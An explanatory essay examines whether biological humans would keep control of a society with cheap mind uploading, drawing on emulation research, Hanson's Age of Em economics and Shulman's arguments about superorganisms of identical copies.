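# Whether Humans Would Keep Control of a Society in Which Mind Uploading Is Cheap and Widespread

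## What mind uploading is, and what it would mean for humans to keep control

Mind uploading is a proposed technology for scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. If the model were good enough, it would remember, reason and decide much as the person did. Neuroscientists call such a model a whole brain emulation, which the economist Robin Hanson shortens to "em", and the everyday word is "upload". A biological human, by contrast, is a person living in a human body.

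Nobody has made a human upload. People already argue about the politics of uploading because computers can copy software, so a society that could run uploads cheaply might soon have more uploads than biological humans. The biological humans, the uploads, the owners of the computers, or the AI systems that run the process could end up making that society's decisions. Experiments have tested only the technology. Since no such society exists to observe, most of the evidence on who would make its decisions comes from argument, economic modeling, historical comparison and expert forecasting.

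### From a brain to a running upload

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) separates emulation from simulation, following a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly and still not be an upload. If someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

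Uploading a particular person starts with preserving and scanning the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, are visible under a light microscope. It also preserves chemical labels that electron microscopes mostly miss. Both methods destroy the brain. Methods for imaging a living brain are far too coarse to map its synapses, so anyone uploaded in this way leaves no biological original behind.

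The resulting map shows which neurons connect, but not how they behave. To work that out, researchers record neurons in living animals, switch some on or off with light, and adjust the model's equations until it responds as the tissue did. They cannot do this for a whole human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues favor learning how structure relates to behavior in worms, fish and flies, and then inferring the behavior of a larger brain from its structure.

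Learning is probably the hardest part to reproduce. Biophysicists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds. But its connections also strengthen over hours, and grow and vanish over weeks, through chemistry that is difficult to watch because the sharpest imaging methods kill the tissue and capture only one moment. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might closely resemble the person at first but become less like them over time.

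The last step is to run the model. A computer updates all the neurons in tiny time steps, feeds in sights, sounds and signals from a virtual or robotic body, and turns the output into speech and movement. Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside whether the result would be conscious. This omission matters less than one might expect for a dispute about power, because an upload that acts as a person would can take a job, give orders or organize a strike whether or not it feels anything.

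### Copying, speed and saved states

The operator of an upload (whoever owns or administers the computers on which it runs) can copy it like any other file. The copy starts with all the first upload's memories and skills but has its own experiences from then on, so after a year the two may disagree about many things. All the copies descended from one person form a clan. The file would probably be a few petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), but a terabit-per-second link would move three petabytes in under seven hours. Raising and schooling a biological lawyer takes about 25 years, while a society with enough computers could make 10,000 copies of an uploaded lawyer within weeks, all with the same training, temperament and blind spots.

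An upload's speed depends on its hardware. At ten times human speed, a 30-day public comment period on a new law would last 300 days for the upload. That speed would be hard to reach with chips like today's. A detailed brain model advances in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip has to finish its step and exchange signals with the others before the next step begins. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds for this. At a hundred times human speed, they would have one microsecond, roughly the time a single message takes to cross the network and come back. A few times human speed looks feasible, but the hundredfold and thousandfold speeds common in writing about uploads would require different machines or a much simpler model of the brain.

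A saved state is a stored snapshot of an upload from which an operator can later start identical copies. It serves as a backup, so an upload can survive the loss of the computer it runs on. It also lets an operator try different ways of persuading the same person. An employer who wants an upload to accept worse terms could start a copy, try an argument, note the reaction, delete the copy and start again from the same snapshot until some wording works. The copy that agrees has no memory of the earlier attempts. Nobody can do this to a biological human, who would remember the first conversation and be warier in the second.

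### Where the technology stands

Researchers have complete wiring maps for a few very small animals, including the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 in its brain. For mammals, they have mapped only small fragments. The largest densely mapped piece of human brain is about one cubic millimeter, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 percent of the whole, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

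Recording the activity of neurons lags behind mapping their wiring. No team has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. The best efforts reach about half of the worm's neurons and about 80 percent of the larval zebrafish brain. Critics of the field often point out that the worm still has no faithful emulation, even though its wiring diagram dates from 1986. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, replies that the worm is difficult to record despite its small size, because a crawling worm swings its head nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that no current tracking software can follow. But researchers who cannot yet check their models against a complete recording of the worm's 300 neurons have little way of knowing how good a model of the human brain's 86 billion would be.

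Teams have already run models with about as many neurons as a human brain, but these models do not emulate a person. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the processors that most AI runs on. According to Schons, the model covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed. Its wiring was an educated guess based on an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and each neuron had about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the number in a real brain.

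Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fruit fly that drew wide attention in March 2026. The team joined an existing model of the fly's brain, with simplified neurons and some 50 million connections from the wiring map, to an existing physical model of its body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world, such as sugar on a leg or dust on an antenna, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. After this activity spreads through the wiring, the program reads a small set of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and moves the body in response. The fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

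The simulated fly cannot learn. Eon Systems says the model largely lacks plasticity, hormones and internal states, so hunger and mating don't change its response to a taste as they would in a real fly. Its visual system runs but has little effect on what it does. A real fly has over 1,000 command neurons, but the program reads only a few. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking.

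That last point makes it unclear how much of the behavior comes from the brain model. *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that two weeks after Eon Systems announced it had "uploaded" a fly, other researchers showed that a neural network built on a worm's wiring could also drive a digital fly body. If a worm's wiring can make a digital fly walk, lifelike walking is weak evidence that the model has the fly's wiring right. Eon Systems itself cautions against treating its demonstration as proof that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

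Schons thinks a human brain model is "likely in the next few decades", partly because the cost of mapping a mouse brain is falling. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that the human labor of checking such a map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole map is feasible in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, better tracing software, and molecular labels that give each neuron its own color. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so new money could change the pace. Stanford has announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain, to be trained on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about the twin's usefulness and feasibility, and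 it might well be only a simulation in the sense above. These dates don't settle whether uploads would come before or after advanced AI, and the order matters a good deal.

### What "cheap" would mean

An upload is cheap when running it for an hour of work costs less than the hourly wage of a biological human who could do the same job. An employer then saves money by replacing the person. If uploads cost more than that, only governments, research projects and the very rich would use them. The cost of the scan matters less because it is spread across every copy. A $1 billion scan shared among a million copies costs $1,000 per copy.

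The running cost depends first on the number of chips. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 GPUs. Calculating from memory gives a similar figure. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so if storing the state of each takes ten bytes, the model needs 1.7 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely rented GPU, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill about 21,000 of them. Using twenty bytes per synapse would double that number, and dropping the weakest half of the synapses would halve it, so each upload would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

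It is less certain whether that many chips could reach human speed. Schons warns that they would spend most of their time moving data. The figure assumes a program that avoids most of this movement by updating each synapse only when a signal reaches it, perhaps once a second.

At 20,000 chips and a round price of $2 per chip-hour, an upload costs $40,000 an hour. That would have to fall a thousandfold, or halve about ten times, to match a biological human paid $40 an hour. The actual price is somewhat higher: an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The figures at that rate are as follows.

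| Chips per upload | Cost per hour | Fall needed to match a $40 wage | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $29,500 | about 740 times | 9.5 |
| 20,000 | $59,000 | 1,475 times | 10.5 |
| 40,000 | $118,000 | 2,950 times | 11.5 |

If the cost halved every two years, the middle row would take 21 years. But H100 rents have risen lately, by 40 percent according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, with AI companies competing for the supply. Newer chips do not yet make jobs limited by memory any cheaper. Nvidia's B300 holds 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much as an H100, but it rents for $10.85 an hour, 3.7 times as much.

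Progress could be faster if neuroscientists learned that an upload can do without most of the biological detail, because the computing requirement might then drop by a factor of a hundred all at once. An upload that ran at five times human speed on the same chips would also lower costs. It would do five hours of work for each hour of rent, which would save more than halving the price of computing twice.

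Uploads could be cheap without being widespread. If each upload needed 20,000 chips, a million uploads would need 20 billion. For uploads to outnumber biological humans, each would have to run on far fewer chips, or factories would have to make far more of them.

### Control over what

The strongest thing people might mean by keeping control is decisional control, which is the power to make and enforce decisions about uploading and society, and to reverse them later. A parliament that bans unlicensed copying cannot enforce the ban if its inspectors cannot tell what a data center is running. If a country gives every copy a vote, the people who passed the law may not have enough votes to repeal it ten years later.

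People could have this power over uploading itself, deciding whom to scan, whom to copy and how often, and whom to pause or delete. Several parties may share those choices. A woman might consent to a scan but not to being copied, while a company stores her saved state under a contract she signed years earlier and an operator in another country has the practical ability to stop her at any moment.

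Control can also mean power over collective decisions, which includes making laws, setting taxes, and commanding the police and the army. Or it can mean each person's control over their own life and property, so that they can choose where to live and what to do, and keep what they own.

People can have one of these without the others. A foreign resident can safely own a house and a business without a vote on the laws that protect them. A small country could hold fair elections while data centers abroad ran thousands of copies of its citizens beyond the reach of its courts. Biological humans who lost control of the process might not notice for some time, since nobody can pause them. An upload would notice very quickly, unless it was paused or deleted first. Whoever can do that controls whether the upload lives, so for an upload, control of the process and control of its own life are nearly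 the same.

### Which humans

"Human" has two meanings in this dispute: a narrow one that covers only biological humans, and a broad one that also includes uploads, because each began as a person and, if the emulation is faithful, still has that person's memories and values. Whether uploads ought to count as human is a moral question, but people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether humans are in control because they use the word differently.

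Suppose a city has 1 million biological humans and 9 million uploads, each with one vote, and a proposal would turn the surrounding farmland over to power plants and data centers. The uploads back it by 6 million to 3 million. The biological humans, who need food, oppose it by 900,000 to 100,000, but it passes by 6.1 million to 3.9 million. Humans have kept control in the broad sense, which counts uploads as human, because a majority of them chose the outcome. In the narrow sense, they have lost control of their city and perhaps of their food supply.

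Now suppose the city's constitution reserves the vote for biological humans. The proposal then fails nine to one. Humans in the narrow sense are firmly in charge, but they make up only a tenth of humans in the broad sense and govern the other nine tenths without their consent.

The two meanings can also lead to different conclusions when no one new joins the population. Suppose half the residents of a city chose to upload, with only one upload each, and everyone kept their vote. In the broad sense, the electorate would be the same people as before. In the narrow sense, humans would have gone from holding every vote to holding half.

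## The view that humans keep their wealth but not their command

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that if uploading were cheap, biological humans would own much of a booming upload economy, at least for a while, but would do almost none of its work and make few of its decisions. He first argued this in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay in the futurist journal Extropy (1994), and developed it into a detailed scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016). He applies ordinary economics to an imagined technology. In a passage from the book reproduced on the economics blog Econlib, he describes his subject as what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it".

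### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's argument starts with an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether the world contains more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which depends partly on whether it could earn some minimum income. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, nobody needs to give the copy any money, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan out of its wages.

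An upload might enjoy the company of her copies or resent the competition, which would reduce or increase the lowest wage at which she thinks another copy is worth making. Either way, she has a reason to keep copying herself until wages fall to that level. Many uploads might reject this reasoning, but a few who accept it could fill the whole market with their copies.

Suppose, for illustration, that a copy costs $6 an hour in hardware and loan payments. Ana, an uploaded lawyer, wants each of her copies to have another $10 an hour to live on, while Ben, also an uploaded lawyer, would settle for $2. When contract lawyers earn $40 an hour, both make copies. Ana stops making them once the wage falls to $16, but Ben continues until it reaches $8. By then most contract lawyers are copies of Ben, and a biological lawyer who needs $15 an hour for food and rent cannot live on the job.

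Hanson told Gizmodo that an upload's wage would end up at the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever premium it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for that kind of job. Training adds almost nothing to the wage because its cost, like that of the scan, is spread across every copy. Hanson expects nearly all wages to lie within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned people are competing for work and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds.

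This result holds only if uploads do not organize to avoid competing with one another. If Ben's clan were the only one that could do the work, it could limit its own numbers and hold the wage at $30, and Hanson allowed in his 1994 essay that some clans might do this. A few rival clans might also collude. Governments could restrict copying too, though Hanson thinks an effective limit would need strong global coordination and extensive surveillance.

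Economists have since worked through a similar problem for AI. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* starts from a standard model in which output Y depends on technology A, labor L and capital K, and a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker produces:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ  and  wage = a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ

In a model of production that gives labor a weight of 0.6 and capital a weight of 0.4, multiplying the workforce by 1,000 through copying cuts the wage by 94 percent if technology and capital stay the same. Either a thousandfold rise in capital or a sixteenfold improvement in technology would cancel the fall. The new workers would presumably build factories and invent things, so wages could hold up for some time. Epoch AI expects them to fall eventually, because nobody can make more land and technology cannot improve forever. If the model also includes land with a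 weight of 0.1, and the other weights are reduced to make room, a thousandfold rise in both labor and capital still halves the wage.

Before the Industrial Revolution, when pay fell below what a family needed to eat, people died, labor became scarcer and pay recovered. Copied workers remove that floor on wages, since they can stay in the market at any wage that covers their hardware and electricity. A biological human could perhaps still find work, but it might not pay enough to buy food. Hanson told Paula Klein, for *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), that uploads are a greater threat to jobs than ordinary machines because they are so similar to humans that if they are better at some jobs, they are probably better at most.

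Work that people value because a human does it might be an exception. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives musical and athletic performance as examples. If there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from everything else, they will spend a growing share of their money on such performances as they get richer. A biological violinist could then earn a good living. But if few biological humans have wages, her audience would have to pay her mostly from capital.

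### Which uploads multiply

Ben's copies fill the market without anyone persuading Ana to accept less. Hanson regards this as natural selection and expects it to work much faster on uploads than on biological humans. Children take decades to raise and often reject their parents' values, whereas a copy starts with the same values as the original. The population of copies can also grow as fast as factories can build hardware and borrowers can pay for it. Before long, the dominant values would be those of the few early uploads who were most willing to work for little and valued life even when it was hard.

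Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, who would be most likely to repay. Hanson also foresees people using drug-like changes or torture on uploads, restarting them from the same saved state until the uploads had the values those people wanted. He doesn't advocate this, and he suspects ordinary people vary enough to make it unnecessary.

Selection would favor the lineages that earned the best long-term return on new copies, new skills and leisure. An upload who made copies for the pleasure of having many would be numerous for a time and then run short of money, while one who disliked copying would end up with a tiny share of the population and of its wealth. Leisure would survive where it made workers more productive, so selection would not favor the poorest life possible.

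Attitudes to death would also change. Suppose an upload can send a copy on a venture that will probably fail, in which case the copy will run out of money and lose its hardware. An upload who thinks of this as dying will usually decline, but one who thinks of it as forgetting a party after drinking too much will accept. Uploads of the second kind will leave more copies whenever such ventures are profitable on average. A society of them would have different ideas from most biological humans about working hours, retirement and what the law should count as killing, and they would be numerous enough and hold enough of the jobs to act on those ideas.

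### The scenario in *The Age of Em*

In the 2016 book, uploads arrive within about a century. The typical upload runs at about 1,000 times human speed, living through almost three years in one human day. Most are copies of the thousand people best suited to the work, or, as Hanson told Klein, of "the best few hundred humans". At any moment, most uploads are short-lived copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Uploads live in a few hot, crowded cities, work at least half their waking hours and earn barely enough to exist. Biological humans live far away, mostly in comfortable retirement. After a year or two, something else replaces this society, and Hanson does not claim to know what.

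These dates come from Hanson's estimate of economic growth. He calculates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed and every 15 years under industry. Growth became 250 times faster with farming and about 67 times faster again with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Each era lasted roughly seven to ten doublings, so one in which the economy doubled monthly would last about a year. Hanson calls such predictions "clearly fantastic" and admits that they rest on a few data points. He also draws on manufacturing, arguing that a 3D printer that can make half its own parts in three days might copy itself completely in one to five weeks.

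Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's who reviewed the book on Econlib (2016), finds both arguments very weak. He thinks even zoning could slow the construction of an upload city, and he would be amazed if uploads so much as doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replies that a skeptic could have listed similar obstacles before farming or industry began. That is a fair reply, but three eras are too few to establish a pattern. The typical speed of uploads is also uncertain, since even a hundredfold speedup would require machines quite different from today's. Hanson also assumed that when uploads arrived, other AI would be less than halfway to human abilities.

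Hanson thinks biological humans would lose influence because people who kept to the old way of life lost it in earlier transitions. Farmers pushed foragers aside, and industrial societies later did the same to farmers. He thinks uploads would feel grateful to biological humans but would not respect them.

### Getting richer while owning less

Hanson expects the human share of wealth to fall while human wealth grows quickly. To see how both can happen, suppose the economy doubles every month, all capital earns the same return, and biological humans begin with half of everything. They continuously reinvest 90 percent of their returns and spend the rest, while uploads reinvest enough to keep total wealth doubling. After t months, total wealth has grown by a factor of 2^t, but human wealth by only 2^(0.9t).

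| Month | Total wealth, compared with the start | Human wealth, compared with the start | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 6 | 64 | 42 | 33% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,783 | 22% |
| 18 | 262,144 | about 75,000 | 14% |
| 24 | about 16.8 million | about 3.2 million | 9.5% |

After two years, biological humans are about three million times richer and own about 9 percent of the economy. Their share depends heavily on how much they reinvest. If they reinvested all their returns, they would keep their half of the economy. If they reinvested 50 percent, they would be 4,096 times richer but own about a hundredth of one percent. People that rich might have trouble spending a tenth of their returns, but losing that tenth to taxes, managers' fees or poor investments would reduce their share just as much.

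Caplan objects to calling humans marginal if they keep their wealth but not their command. If foragers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, he says, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ran a company. They would be wealthy and "ultimately in charge", as shareholders are. Hanson partly agrees in *Caplan on Age of Em*, saying that biological humans could own most of the upload world for a while and direct how its spare resources are spent.

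Caplan's comparison works less well over time. If humans started with 90 percent in the illustration, they would lose their majority in less than nine months. The managers' speed would weaken human control sooner. Managers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 30 days' notice of a shareholders' meeting as 82 years. By the time the owners voted to dismiss them, the managers could have retired and the company could have doubled in size. Hanson pointed out, in a reply to a reader of Caplan's review, that stockholders have little control over public companies even now.

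Average human wealth also doesn't show how people with nothing to invest would fare. Most people's main asset is their ability to work, which uploads would make nearly worthless. Hanson advises people to hold mutual funds and real estate, to sell a fraction of their future wages for shares, or to buy insurance against the arrival of uploads. In an exchange with the sociologist James Hughes, he blamed inequality among humans in this scenario on some people's failure to insure. Seth Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, quotes the view in Hanson's book that those with no stake in the upload economy are "likely to starve".

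How much wealth a person would need depends mainly on growth. In the illustration, someone with $1,000 could spend about $70 a month at first and $2,900 a month half a year later. If the economy grew only twice as fast as it does now, which is the most Caplan can easily imagine, $1,000 would earn about $90 in a year, and most displaced workers would need public support. Hanson would rather tax uploads and share the proceeds than ban them, although he notes that, if each copy is counted as a person, this would move money from the poor to the relatively rich.

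### Why Hanson expects uploads to respect human property

A few hundred clans that hold nearly all the jobs could presumably take what biological humans own. Hanson replies that many groups in any society could seize power if their members acted together, but they seldom try. Short people could kill all the tall people, for example, but they don't, because they know that blond people might be next and some of their close friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighboring nations, or slaves and their owners.

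In the book, Hanson compares biological humans to retirees. Workers today do not kill pensioners and take their savings, partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial system that protects everyone's savings, and partly because pensioners are their parents and friends. Hanson concedes that workers expect to grow old themselves, while no upload expects to become a biological human. But uploads would also retire, moving to slower, cheaper hardware as they became less adaptable after a subjective century or so of work. They would then be as vulnerable as biological humans, so an upload saving for retirement would have a selfish reason to want courts that protect slow people's savings.

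In the wealth illustration, uploads would gain little by seizing human wealth, because their own wealth grows so fast. At the start, taking the human half would double what uploads own, but so would a month of growth. After two years, taking the remaining 9.5 percent would gain them as much as about four days of growth. If that theft frightened lenders and closed the courts for a week, uploads as a group would lose more than they gained. A single clan could still profit from a theft that hurt everyone else. Four days is also about 11 years for an upload at the typical speed, so one living on a subsistence wage might not want to wait.

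Hanson's history of earlier transitions is less reassuring than his comparison of humans to retirees. The foragers whom farmers displaced did not become wealthy landlords. Hanson finds that the gains from each transition spread more widely than those from the one before, but he says the move to an upload economy would break that trend.

### A small risk repeated many times

Caplan's main objection to the retiree argument is that many generations of uploads would pass within a small part of one human generation. He calculates that even if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in one human year would be around 40 percent. In a later Econlib post, he adds that the risk would probably rise, because within a few of their own generations uploads would have a separate identity and social networks. They would also vastly outnumber the human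 rentiers, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing.

Caplan's figure implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 39 percent. At Hanson's typical speed, uploads experience 1,000 years in one human year, or 40 generations of 25 years each. The risk is then 18 percent over one human year and 33 percent over two. If the chance per generation were a tenth as large, the two-year risk would be about 4 percent. Nobody has data on the chance per generation, and Caplan offers 0.5 percent only as a supposition.

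Generations of uploads might also differ from human ones in a way that supports Hanson's argument. Copies started from an old saved state would remember their biological parents and friends as if they had seen them last week. But the number of such copies would depend on demand from employers, who might by then prefer workers with more recent training.

Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more comfort than he intended, because "a reasonable hope" is far from "don't worry". Caplan then asked again whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. It is a good question, and Hanson's reply doesn't answer it. Anyone defending the retiree argument would have to show that shared institutions keep the risk per generation far below 0.5 percent, or that these institutions grow stronger as uploads come to depend on them. Caplan himself does not expect a revolt, because he thinks employers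 would copy only docile people.

### Taking the income without a revolt

Uploads might not need force to impoverish humans. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that "hypersmart" uploads should be able to find a way to take all the income from biological humans, who would then go extinct unless uploads gave them some sort of welfare. Baum's review makes a similar argument and lists trickery, threats and enticement as the likely methods.

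Hanson, in *Baum on Age of Em*, answers that some people have always been much smarter than others, yet the less smart have usually kept their wealth. Wealth and intelligence are only weakly correlated today, and retirees hold much property although they are physically, mentally and socially less powerful than workers. This is good evidence against a general rule that the smartest take everything. It is weaker evidence about uploads, because smart people have never been able to think a thousand times faster than the people they negotiate contracts with, as uploads might.

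Biological humans could hire upload lawyers, though, who would charge little more than they cost to run and could read that contract as fast as its author. Such a lawyer would also have a reason to be honest. Hanson expects clans to be legally liable for their members' actions and to guard their reputations closely, so one copy that cheated a client could put millions of others out of work. The client would still have to take the lawyer's word for most of it and rely on courts run by other uploads.

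Honest competition could also erode human wealth. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* predicts that biological humans will do well from their investments at first, then lose ground as "wilier ems" outcompete them and resources flow to companies that uploads control. A fund that owned shares in every company would protect people from picking the wrong ones. But Hanson expects private companies to play a larger part in an upload economy than they do now, and the fund could buy shares in these only if their upload owners agreed to sell.

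### Living apart

Hanson's 1994 essay recommends keeping the peace by integrating uploads as fully as possible, so that they live and work among biological humans and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. It advises against banishing uploads to space or the sea, and more strongly against taxing them especially heavily or making them property by law.

Hanson's own scenario makes much of this difficult. Uploads crowd into a few cities that are too hot for biological humans, who live far away. Differences in speed would separate them even if they lived close together. To an upload at 1,000 times human speed, a one-second pause in conversation lasts almost 17 minutes, and a five-minute call to a biological sister takes about three and a half days. Slower uploads could keep up such friendships, but the typical worker could not without slowing down. Hanson's own account of when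 groups turn violent implies that this separation is dangerous. Financial ties would survive it better than social ones, because an upload can hold shares in the same fund as a biological human without speaking to one.

Debt also strains the financial ties. According to the essay, people without wages can get richer only if a large enough fraction of upload wages goes to repaying loans. Uploads who earned barely enough to exist would therefore make regular payments to people who did no work. While courts enforced those debts, lenders would favor clans that repaid, and such clans would multiply. But a group of clans strong enough to cancel all its debts at once would have even more money for copies, so selection would favor repayment only while default remained dangerous.

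Hanson thinks biological humans should worry less about clever uploads than about how soon the upload era would end. The protection he describes depends on uploads needing the same courts and markets as humans, and he says he has little idea whether whatever came after uploads would need them. On his timetable, people who retired when uploads took over the economy would face that change within two years.

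## The view that power would gather in groups of identical copies

In Hanson's scenario, uploads mostly look after themselves and rely on courts to stop others from robbing them. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that copying would push wages down to subsistence, but he thinks the competition would favor superorganisms. These are groups of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. If he is right, biological humans would have to deal with a few very large powers, or only one, whose members almost never defy the group.

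### What a group gains when its members accept deletion

People work much better at some times than at others because they get tired, distracted and bored, and they do nothing useful while asleep. A superorganism could regularly save a worker's state, find the moment when it was working best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task. Once the copy finished, the group would delete it and give its hardware to the next one. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what the job required, and the group would then save its state and start further copies from there. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

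That seems plausible. Suppose an upload living a normal day works 12 hours out of 24, at an average of 70 percent of its best rate. It does the equivalent of 8.4 hours of its best work. If it instead restarted at its peak every hour, the same hardware would yield 24 hours of its best work, nearly three times as much. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three.

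Shulman expects a larger gain from experiments. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one upload by different methods, test them, keep the best as the starting point for the next round and delete the rest. It could also alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. If each round raised output by 5 percent, fifty rounds would raise it more than elevenfold. Some improvements would work only on the upload the group had experimented on, so a group that started early would be hard to catch.

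A group that had bred a better worker would also want to stop others from copying it. Patents might not be enough, because labor would make up so much of a business's costs that piracy would be extremely profitable. A superorganism could limit its own numbers and keep its prices high, since none of its members would leave to make copies of themselves.

All this requires uploads who don't mind ending. Shulman points to a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey did not cover the harder case, in which one copy ends and another that split from it days earlier carries on. People can also accept death without believing they survive it. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country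 might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies would take up her commitments.

### Keeping the copies loyal

Fresh copies share the same loyalties, so an operator can test some of them to learn about the rest. Shulman proposes psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. One test might convince a copy that its commander was dead and that a rival was offering it the treasury. Hanson expects uploads to agree to spend time in simulations they cannot tell from reality. An upload in any unusual situation would then behave well in case it was being tested.

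A copy's values can change as it gains experience, and this value drift might divide a group that began in perfect agreement. Shulman proposes replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. Salamon calls this "reboot from disk" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, and adds that a Big Brother government could use it too.

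If 5 percent of the officers in a police force of a million lost faith in their orders over a year of service, the force would end the year with 50,000 doubters. If a fresh copy replaced each officer every night, and doubts arose at an even rate, about 137 officers would lose faith each day, and each would have at most a day to find the others.

However, identical officers would share their weaknesses as well as their loyalties. An enemy who stole the saved state could find a lie or threat that worked on one copy, then use it on the whole force in one morning. A million biological officers would be less reliable day to day, but no single lie or threat would work on all of them.

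### Why rivals would have to copy the practice

At subsistence wages, even a modest advantage in productivity can determine who can pay for hardware. Suppose an hour of computing yields $8 of work from an ordinary upload and $16 from a member of a superorganism. The superorganism can afford up to $16 an hour in rent, and once it bids the rent above $8, ordinary uploads who live on their wages have to stop running. Biological humans who own computers would benefit at first because they could charge more, but more and more of their tenants would be superorganisms.

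A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thinks it might struggle to enforce the ban without upload police, who might have to come from a superorganism to stay reliable. The ban could also weaken the country. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size, and the one that permits superorganisms doubles its economy every four weeks while the other takes five. The first economy would be six times as large after a year and about 37 times as large after two. The second country might drop its ban to keep up. If it didn't, the first might eventually be strong enough to disarm it.

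This pressure depends heavily on how fast upload economies grow. If the first country grew by 6 percent a year and the second by 4.8 percent, the same proportional advantage, the gap after two years would be about 2 percent, which many voters would accept in exchange for a ban.

### Two powers with weapons of mass destruction

Shulman thinks superorganisms would also be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would see an attack as a 90 percent chance of dying, which ought to deter them. Shulman argues that for members of a superorganism, who accept deletion every working day, the same losses would be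 no worse than ordinary turnover, because they could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it from saved states.

A superorganism that fell from a billion members to 100 million would need a little over three doublings to recover. At one doubling a month, that would take under four months. At the 15-year doubling time that Hanson gives for industrial economies, it would take about 50 years.

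The uploads in the example don't fear death, but a superorganism would still have other reasons to avoid war. Retaliation would kill uploads by destroying their computers and power stations, and Hanson expects them to fear that destruction even if they don't fear dying. A power that completely destroyed its enemy might also find few spoils left except land and raw materials. If a third power of equal size had stayed out of the war, it would then be ten times as strong as the winner. A superorganism would therefore be easier to deter than the example suggests, though probably still harder to deter than a nation of individuals.

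Any biological humans living in the attacking country would have the most to lose, because they would face the same 90 percent chance of death as everyone else and nobody could restore them from a saved state.

### Police, tyrants and treaty inspectors

The loyalty that makes a superorganism dangerous to other countries could also make a government very strong at home. Shulman imagines billions of copies made from tested saved states staffing an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the other residents. They could keep people from building weapons of mass destruction, enforce limits on copying and uphold a liberal democratic constitution. They could equally impose "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

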